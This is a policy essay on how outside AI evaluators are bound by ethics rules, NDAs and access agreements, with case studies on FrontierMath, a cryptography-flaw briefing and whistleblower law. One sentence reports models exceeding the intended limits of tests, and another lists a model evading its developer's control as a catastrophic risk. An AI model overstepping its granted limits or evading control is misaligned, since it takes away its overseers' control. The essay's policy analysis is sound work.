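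Britain's approach gives managers more room to adapt the rules to AI testing, but outsiders can't easily tell what managers have decided in each case. The rules haven't stopped UK AISI from hiring senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the institute's larger budget may have helped with recruiting at least as much as the rules' flexibility did. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became the institute, had invested in Anthropic and agreed with the government on steps to manage the conflict. For up to two years after leaving, civil servants may need approval to take a new job, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period.

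The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the EU's Staff Regulations apply to its officials. Officials can't handle a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. They also can't hold an interest in a company that the Commission regulates or deals with if that interest is large enough to impair their independence. The regulations set no fixed threshold, so the Commission has to judge each case. For two years after leaving, officials must tell the Commission before taking a new job, and the Commission can forbid work that conflicts with its interests.

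The AI Office also gets advice from a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, who can warn it about dangerous models and help evaluate them. Under the EU's AI Act, panel members must be independent of every AI provider, keep what they learn confidential and publish a declaration of their interests. The declarations matter because an expert who had bet against a developer could profit from warning the office about its models. The public can't check such declarations for most American testers.

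## What access agreements and NDAs require of evaluators

Criminal statutes bind federal testers regardless of what the government has agreed with a developer. Fewer such rules apply to staff at METR and Apollo Research, two private organizations that test unreleased models. More therefore depends on their *access agreements*, the contracts under which developers let them test. These normally include an *NDA* (non-disclosure agreement), which forbids revealing specified information. Most access agreements are secret, but OpenAI has published parts of its own. The published parts don't mention trading, but they forbid testers from using what they learn for anything except the test.

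### The US government's agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing center was then called, signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for the institute's access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* notes that the memorandums were voluntary and carried no penalties, unlike a bill then awaiting the California governor's decision.

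The center later renegotiated both agreements. When it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said the earlier partnerships now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part, so any promise of secrecy has to cover people outside the Commerce Department.

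NIST's announcements summarize the agreements but don't reproduce them. The summaries don't state how long before release testing starts, whether the developer can block publication of a report, how long confidentiality lasts, or what happens to someone who breaches it. They also don't mention any limits on testers' investments beyond the ethics laws.

The secret terms may resemble those of NIST's standard contract for joint research, the Cooperative Research and Development Agreement. The law behind these contracts bars the agency from disclosing a partner's trade secrets or confidential business information. It also lets the agency withhold, for up to five years, similar information that the joint work produces. But NIST called the 2024 documents memorandums of understanding, so they may not follow this model.

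Anyone can request the texts under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential business information, and agencies usually consult the company before releasing any, so the copy might be heavily redacted. Redacting a clause on testers' own trading would be hard to justify, since it would reveal nothing about a model.

### The White House framework

The White House finished its framework for early government access to models by the August 1, 2026 deadline but wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

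The fullest public account, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026, in Chinese), describes a closed meeting on August 4 between the National Cyber Director's office and more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials shared the framework's details only with the companies that attended, and said it wouldn't apply to open-weight models for now. Attendees were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so the text may not have been final. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement "soft compliance" because companies have little room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

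Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

Trump's order called for insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements, so the framework may contain the only federal conflict rules written specifically for early access to AI models. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test that decides which models it covers, since a developer that knew the passing score could train a model to fall just short of it. There is a much weaker case for hiding whether officials who hear the results may trade on them and how long any restriction lasts, since colleagues who haven't read those rules can't report a breach.

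### Britain's arrangements

Britain published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These are legally non-binding statements of intent about research and economic cooperation, not testing contracts.

More is known about what UK AISI has received than about what it promised in return. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, the institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI met with the testers about once a week and gave them custom configurations and non-public resources, which helped them find failures that outside attackers would struggle to reproduce. The summary doesn't cover how long UK AISI's staff must keep results secret, whether OpenAI could stop the institute from publishing them, or whether staff accepted any limits on trading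 beyond the civil service rules.

### What OpenAI's contracts require

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes clauses from its contracts with outside testers. Some clauses call the tester the "Supplier" and others the "Receiving Party", so they may come from different contracts, and a given tester may not have agreed to all of them.

The confidentiality clause covers what testers learn about OpenAI's products and business, the work they produce and the terms of the contract. An unreleased model's outputs are confidential too. So a tester who writes a new exam and scores the model's answers can't reveal the score, even though OpenAI didn't supply it.

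The clause on permitted use matters most for trading. Testers promise not to use confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise, other than to perform Services for OpenAI". The clause does not mention trading or betting, but it forbids testers from using this information to short a software company's shares or bet on a launch date.

Testers may publish noncommercial research based on their work if it doesn't reveal confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing first. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular published after such a review. METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

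Developers can use this kind of veto to mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 30% of an evaluator's reports are unfavorable, and the developer approves 95% of the favorable reports but only 60% of the unfavorable ones. Of every 1,000 reports, 665 favorable and 180 unfavorable ones would be published, so readers would see only 21% unfavorable reports. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has used its veto this way, but its contract terms are confidential, so a tester whose report it blocked might not be free to say so.

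Some ways of protecting secrets leave the evaluator more independent. In one case described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), METR read an unredacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

Confidentiality lasts two years from when the tester receives the information, or for as long as the information remains a trade secret. A model's launch doesn't always end that obligation early. If a tester examines an early version in March and OpenAI releases a later version in April, the tester can publish research on the April version, but the March results stay confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication. Two years is more than long enough to prevent most profitable trades, because test scores lose their value quickly.

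The clauses OpenAI published set no fixed penalty. OpenAI could sue a tester who broke them, but if the tester made $20,000 by betting on a launch date, OpenAI may be unable to prove that it lost anything. Ending a tester's access is easier than suing and would probably hurt a testing organization more. But OpenAI could end access just as easily over an honest report that it disliked.

The contracts let testers disclose what a court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure, so an NDA wouldn't stop investigators from getting evidence about a suspicious trade. Whistleblower laws create further exceptions.

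### How a promise of secrecy can bar trading

Prosecutors can bring a misappropriation case even if the access agreement never mentions trading. A tester who sees what an unreleased OpenAI model can do and then shorts a software company's shares has deceived OpenAI, which granted access only for testing. The tester's confidentiality promise also helps prosecutors under SEC Rule 10b5-2.

If the agreement required only secrecy, a tester who traded on confidential information could argue that they kept their promise because they told nobody. The courts left that question open in Mark Cuban's case. OpenAI's ban on using the information for other purposes largely removes this defense. The ban would be even more useful in a case about trading a launch-date contract, because Rule 10b5-2 covers only securities.

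The organization also signs the access agreement, but an employee would place the trade. OpenAI requires its suppliers to ensure that their staff sign confidentiality agreements or otherwise owe duties consistent with the supplier's own. This probably covers outside testers, since some of their contracts call them suppliers. If a small organization skipped this step, it would be much harder to prove that the employee owed OpenAI a duty.

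An evaluator who has tested the next models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can compare them, and so may have a better idea than any one company's staff of which company will lead a public ranking next month. OpenAI's clause protects only OpenAI's information, but a bet on the ranking would probably use all three companies' secrets, so it could breach all three contracts.

### Payment, shares and individual testers

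OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and credits.

Fixed payments remove the crudest incentive to write a favorable report, but an evaluator may still worry about the next contract. Suppose it expects four more contracts worth $200,000 each, and a harsh report would cut its chance of getting each one by 20 percentage points. The report would cost it an expected

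0.20 × 4 × $200,000 = $160,000.

An unpaid evaluator faces similar pressure if it needs access to do its work. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as small organizations that could easily come to depend on the companies they test.

Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client can threaten an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If all clients paid the same, an evaluator would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that specializes in these models would struggle to stay under either limit without other income.

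Personal shareholdings can create a conflict even at an organization that accepts no money. The clauses that OpenAI published don't address shareholdings. Unless other terms do, each evaluator sets its own rules. No common ban on holding shares applies across evaluators. Many frontier AI experts own equity in the companies that need testing, and former staff of private developers often can't sell it quickly.

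The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and other organizations founded in December 2025, has started to standardize some of these rules. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer. The disclosure rule could conflict with OpenAI's contracts, which make their own terms confidential, so an evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to reveal what it is paid. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers can't check them for conflicts. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* includes possible conflicts in the minimum that evaluators should publish.

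Developers also hire individual red-teamers. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries used early versions for several months before the launch. If each of 100 people had an independent 1% chance of misusing what they learned, the chance that at least one would do so was

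1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

An individual red-teamer has no compliance office and may have no employer with a conflicts policy, so the contract has to provide nearly all the protection against conflicts of interest. OpenAI has said that it pays members of its red-teaming network and that projects are often subject to NDAs.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over an evaluator's contract concerns disclosure rather than trading. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. It kept the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, for which job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 each. They signed NDAs and were not allowed to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors.

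On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. A contractor for Epoch AI then complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors hadn't known who was paying for their work.

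OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. One commenter on LessWrong estimated from the job advertisements that the whole project cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

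Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had prevented the group from disclosing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Besiroglu apologized and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

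Epoch AI later gave a slightly different account, saying the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if the contract required secrecy only about OpenAI's identity and access. Besiroglu had acknowledged telling some contributors about the funding without naming the company. So the contract explains why the mathematicians didn't know OpenAI was involved, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling all of them that an AI company was the sponsor.

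OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Several commenters thought it mattered more that OpenAI could still test many experimental models on them and keep the changes that raised their scores. Its rivals couldn't do this because they didn't have the problems.

The o3 score was also hard to check because the holdout set wasn't finished. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said the group was still developing it. The mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier figure was false, because that figure came from a different version that probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had also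 changed.

The contributors' NDAs covered only the problems, according to The Decoder. If a contributor had somehow heard o3's score before the announcement and bet on it, the NDA would have done little to help a prosecutor.

Epoch AI promised to disclose who sponsors its benchmarks and who can see the data, and to tell future contributors before they start work. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. It kept working for OpenAI, which had by then commissioned even harder problems. Better disclosure lets mathematicians decide whether to take part and helps readers judge a score, but a company that owns the test still has an advantage.

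### Proposals for independent evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine developers' safety practices as well as their models. They would bar an audit's leader from owning shares directly in the company under review, require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs, and impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. Several of the paper's 48 contributors work for organizations that would gain business from more audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Their proposals still deserve consideration, since most would restrict those contributors' own organizations.

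They also want to change who pays auditors. Insurers could hire them, since an insurer loses money if an auditor understates a risk. The money could also come from a pool managed by regulators or a levy on the industry. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. In the $160,000 example, the evaluator loses money because a harsh report makes future contracts less likely. If the clearinghouse assigned work without regard to past findings, that expected loss would fall to zero.

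An experiment outside AI provides decent evidence for this idea. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own. Some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the assignment alone.

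The US and British governments also test models, although developers decide whether to let them, so the federation somewhat overstates the problem when it argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on developers and the testers they select. The opt-in fee is the proposal's main weakness, because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. The clearinghouse's staff would also need their own trading rules, because they would see which developers had requested an audit and when, and could often guess a launch date from that.

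Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must in many cases have independent evaluators assess their most capable models, as long as they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. The exception for a shortage of evaluators could matter a lot, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time. Strict rules on evaluators' shareholdings would reduce that number.

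A professional body for evaluators could also punish misconduct more effectively than a single developer can. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that such bodies investigate complaints and expel members when appropriate. A tester who traded on OpenAI's secrets would then risk losing work from every developer.

### Would developers grant less access?

The main objection to stricter rules is that developers would let fewer outsiders test their models. Access is mostly voluntary, and developers sometimes withhold it already. Anthropic, for example, declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when that is.

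Developers also have good reasons to be careful about access. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of a test. Some cyber tests deliberately use models with weakened safeguards, so a developer may reasonably prefer a few testers with excellent security to a larger, more independent group.

The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A developer loses nothing if evaluators can't trade on its secrets, own its shares or hide their conflicts. Those rules make its information safer, so they should make it more willing to grant access. But it would give up control if it could no longer choose its auditor or veto a report, and those changes are the most likely to shrink a voluntary system.

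Some developers nevertheless support more independent testing. 高 reported that Google has proposed an independent body with industry backing and federal oversight to verify voluntary safety audits, and that Anthropic wants mandatory testing. If the law required testing, a developer couldn't avoid a strict evaluator by refusing all of them, though it could still give evaluators too little time or information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw unfavorable conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A developer would then have to consider whether showing an auditor a bad result would hurt it more than a report noting that it had refused.

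## Leaks, private briefings and protected disclosures

An NDA usually forbids nearly all early disclosure, but people reveal capability results for different reasons. In a *leak for gain*, someone passes on a secret for money or a favor, as the Flextronics executive did when he sold details of an unreleased Apple product. A *careless leak* has no such purpose, as when Anthropic accidentally exposed its Mythos drafts or when an engineer drops a boastful hint on social media. In a *selective briefing*, a developer or a government deliberately tells a few outsiders, usually to give them time to prepare. A *report of danger* comes from someone who thinks other people are at risk and ought to know.

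One disclosure can fit more than one of these descriptions. In December 2026, an executive who had received a selective briefing about encryption warned the public in vague terms, and bitcoin fell 14% by the next morning.

### The encryption scare, day by day

In late November, people online were speculating that AI could break the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a rumor that AI would soon settle P vs. NP, a question open for 55 years whose answer could matter a great deal for encryption. Another rumor was that an AI lab had cracked the encryption behind online banking. *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk helped spread it. Lab employees also fed the speculation with vague social media posts, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, which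 also describes researchers who claimed to have seen the findings.

On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. It also turned out to be unrelated to the findings that caused the alarm later that week.

On Tuesday, Fortune interviewed Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic. Prince said the labs' announced math results had been "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption. He said any result that did would have to be shared very carefully with "critical parties".

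On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. In its notice, the agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). But in a joint statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, since a flaw can endanger secrets that must be kept for decades without putting bank accounts at risk this month.

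Eight large technology companies, including Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's call. Robinson, in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, lists SpaceX as a ninth. That night Prince wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Torpey (2026) reports his later posts in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*. When people asked what was affected, Prince told them to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods. Asked whether a standard form of RSA had been cracked, he replied, "There are things worse than that," but later deleted it. By about 2 a.m. he wrote that "we're not doomed" and that people should follow the NSA's guidelines.

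Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to authorize payments. Its price fell from about $59,300 shortly after the posts to about $50,900 on Thursday morning, and the cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Roughly 20 million bitcoins exist, so bitcoin's fall accounts for about $168 billion.

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 soon afterward, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

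### Who knew, and for how long

Researchers at the two labs knew first, but the joint statement withholds the exact dates of discovery. The best public account is a December 7 New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* relays the report. If the report is right, some Anthropic staff knew about the weakness one to two months before the NSA's warning.

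The government has known about the labs' general progress for longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the government's private conversations with the labs to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center that they were advancing much faster than expected on the math behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it's unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei wrote that the labs hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The reported October discovery goes further than this, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the work or come from sources who disagree about how far the labs had got.

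Nobody has published a list of the executives who were briefed, or said who briefed them and when. Prince's two public comments suggest that he learned something between Tuesday's interview and Wednesday night, but he may already have known on Tuesday and kept it secret. Signing the companies' statement doesn't show that a company knew the details either, since any security firm could sensibly support better encryption.

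Some outsiders got close to the secret by reading carefully. On Wednesday, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the text of the NSA's advisory that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, objected that the NSA had dropped one of those curves from its approved list years ago. The later report about elliptic curves supports Valsorda's guess. Anyone who had sold bitcoin because of his guess would have been trading on public information.

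### Why bitcoin fell

Prince's posts probably made the fall worse, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The official warnings and Valsorda's analysis had come out the same day. Four bitcoin wallets untouched since around 2010 also each moved 50 bitcoin to new addresses, which may have frightened traders who were already worried about the security of old wallets.

Borrowed money also made the fall steeper. A trader who puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price drops 10%, so exchanges sell such holdings automatically before that point. These sales push the price down further and trigger more sales. Exchanges closed more than $2 billion of positions built with borrowed money.

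Bitcoin's longer price record also weakens the case against Prince. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since September 4. If it was worth about $44,000 at the time, it must have started above $73,000 and had lost roughly a fifth of its value before Prince posted anything. It fell another 15% between Thursday's low and Saturday, after he had softened his message.

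### What a briefed executive could trade

Someone who shorted $100,000 of bitcoin at $59,300 and bought it back at $50,900 would have made about $14,200 before costs. Buying Cloudflare shares would have returned about as much. They rose 15% on Thursday because the company already offers post-quantum encryption, according to Landymore (2026) in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting” About the End of the Internet*. Prince cofounded Cloudflare, so he had a financial interest in how investors reacted to the news. He said he held no cryptocurrency, and no public evidence suggests that he traded on the briefing.

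The law treats those two trades differently. A Cloudflare executive who bought the company's shares between a secret briefing and the warning would probably be committing ordinary insider trading. For the bitcoin trade, the government would have to show that the executive broke a promise to whoever gave the briefing, and the terms of the briefings are secret. The Eddie Murphy rule probably wouldn't cover the bitcoin trade, because its ban on tips is aimed at officials who pass on information for personal gain, and an official briefing isn't given for personal gain.

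VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, so a lab researcher who shorted bitcoin in October couldn't have known how long to wait. The people who drafted and approved Wednesday's statements knew the timing, including lawyers and press officers who may not have understood the math.

By December 8, no regulator or prosecutor had announced an inquiry into trades made before the warnings. That is weak evidence that nobody traded, because only a few days had passed and investigators rarely announce their inquiries. Suspicious trades would also be hard to identify, because Bitcoin had been falling for three months and many people without inside information were already betting against it. An investigator would want a list of who was briefed and the dates of discovery that the labs have withheld from the public.

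The one legal claim under public discussion concerns false warnings. EconoTimes' *Deaton Says Bitcoin, Futures and ETF Traders May Have Claims* (2026) reports that lawyer John Deaton thinks traders who lost money might be able to sue if the warnings were knowingly or recklessly false. That looks hard to prove against Prince, since the labs have confirmed that they found real weaknesses.

Selective briefings are still worth having. Cloudflare can protect many websites if it learns of a flaw early, and publishing the flaw first would help attackers. But the people briefed should promise not to trade on the information or hint at it in public. Defenders learned little from Prince's hints that the NSA hadn't already told them, while other people were left to imagine the worst.

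### OpenAI's exit agreements

Rules against talking can also silence people who have seen a danger. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity and released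 most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

A clause like this can deter people from speaking even if the company never enforces it. An employee who has $2 million of vested equity and sees a 10% chance of losing it by speaking faces an expected loss of $200,000. Because former employees also couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell whether their silence showed confidence in the company.

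In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers they worried about weren't illegal. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Around the same time, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism of the company, and said it was dropping the practice.

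### Who can report a danger, and to whom

Since 2011, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. The rule covers private companies, including OpenAI, and its protection isn't limited to employees. In 2024, J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid $18 million over agreements that had restricted its clients. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to report a possible breach to the SEC whatever the access agreement requires.

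But the rule covers only securities law. A tester who finds that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons has nothing to report to the SEC unless the developer has misled investors about it. Such a case is more likely now that Anthropic is a listed company and has to describe its risks to shareholders. Anthropic is also now subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies, and often those of their contractors, who report fraud on shareholders. The act doesn't protect people who go to reporters. The Ninth Circuit ruled this way in 2011 in the case of two auditors whom Boeing fired after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper.

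California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the main American law written for this problem. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain reports, including reports of dangers that break no law. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

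SB 53's protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors and outside evaluators, and may not cover an engineer on another team who happens to find an alarming result. The stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

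The encryption findings show another gap. If an Anthropic researcher had thought in October that the company was telling too few people about the weakness, SB 53 might well not have protected them. The law's list of catastrophic incidents includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. It doesn't clearly include a model finding a flaw in encryption that people could then exploit.

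The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more cases. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a developer's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. Neither chamber appears to have passed it, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

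The European Union has the broadest protection. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former employees as well as current ones, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. People can go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act within the deadline, usually three months. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and the directive doesn't override the rules on classified information. It would also be little practical help to an engineer in San Francisco whose employer retaliates there.

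| Rule | People protected | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including contractors and outside evaluators | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and often of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
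| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | A suspected breach of any law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| California SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, breaches of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Serious dangers, security lapses, breaches of federal law involving AI | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, the employer |
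| EU whistleblower directive | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer, the authorities, sometimes the public |

Government testers come under a separate law, the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects a CAISI employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The Act may not cover an employee who gives a developer's secrets to a reporter, because the Trade Secrets Act forbids that. The employee can safely take the same information to the Commerce Department's inspector general.

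### Can one rule stop leaks for gain and protect warnings?

If a tester shorts a developer's shares and then tells California's attorney general that the developer's model is dangerous, the law can punish the trade and still protect the report, because they are separate acts. The EU whistleblower directive treats motive as irrelevant because withholding protection from people with selfish motives would lose some accurate warnings.

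In the United States, a whistleblower whose tip leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money. This reward is a better incentive to speak than trading profits because it depends on the SEC finding a real violation, while a short seller profits from a panic even if the warning was false.

Public warnings are harder to handle because they can move prices at once. Britain's Employment Rights Act is a fairly good model. In most cases, it protects a worker who goes to the press only if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, have acted reasonably and aren't acting for personal gain. Rewards provided by law don't count as personal gain. In AI, the rule on personal gain would deny protection to someone who had sold the story to a hedge fund or placed a bet beforehand. It shouldn't exclude a researcher who owns shares in the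 developer, since they would usually lose money by giving a warning.

A ban on hints would do little to hinder honest warnings. An employee who posts that something frightening is coming gives traders a clue without telling anyone enough to fix the problem. A company can forbid such posts and still leave staff free to give full details to someone who can act on them.

All of this assumes that some authority will listen. In the encryption case, the government already knew about the findings and was helping to decide what to disclose and when. A researcher who thought officials were withholding the findings from the public for too long could have gone to Congress, though perhaps without clear legal protection. Going to a newspaper would have carried a large personal risk. Sabin also notes that President Trump's family has investments tied to digital currencies, which would have given such a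 researcher another reason to doubt that the White House should decide the timing.

Evaluators don't have to wait for Congress to fix the gap in their protection. An access agreement could forbid testers from trading or betting on what they learn, while stating that nothing in it prevents them from reporting a serious danger to named authorities, whether or not the danger involves a crime. A developer that accepts the ban on trading and betting but refuses the reporting clause is protecting more than its trade secrets.

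## Choosing when to reveal a capability result

An executive can profit from the timing of a capability result's publication without leaking the result or trading while it is secret. Suppose the executive plans to sell $10 million of shares on a known date, and the developer has a test result that will raise the share price by 5%. If the developer publishes the result the day before the sale instead of the day after, the executive gets an extra $500,000 from buyers who have also seen the result.

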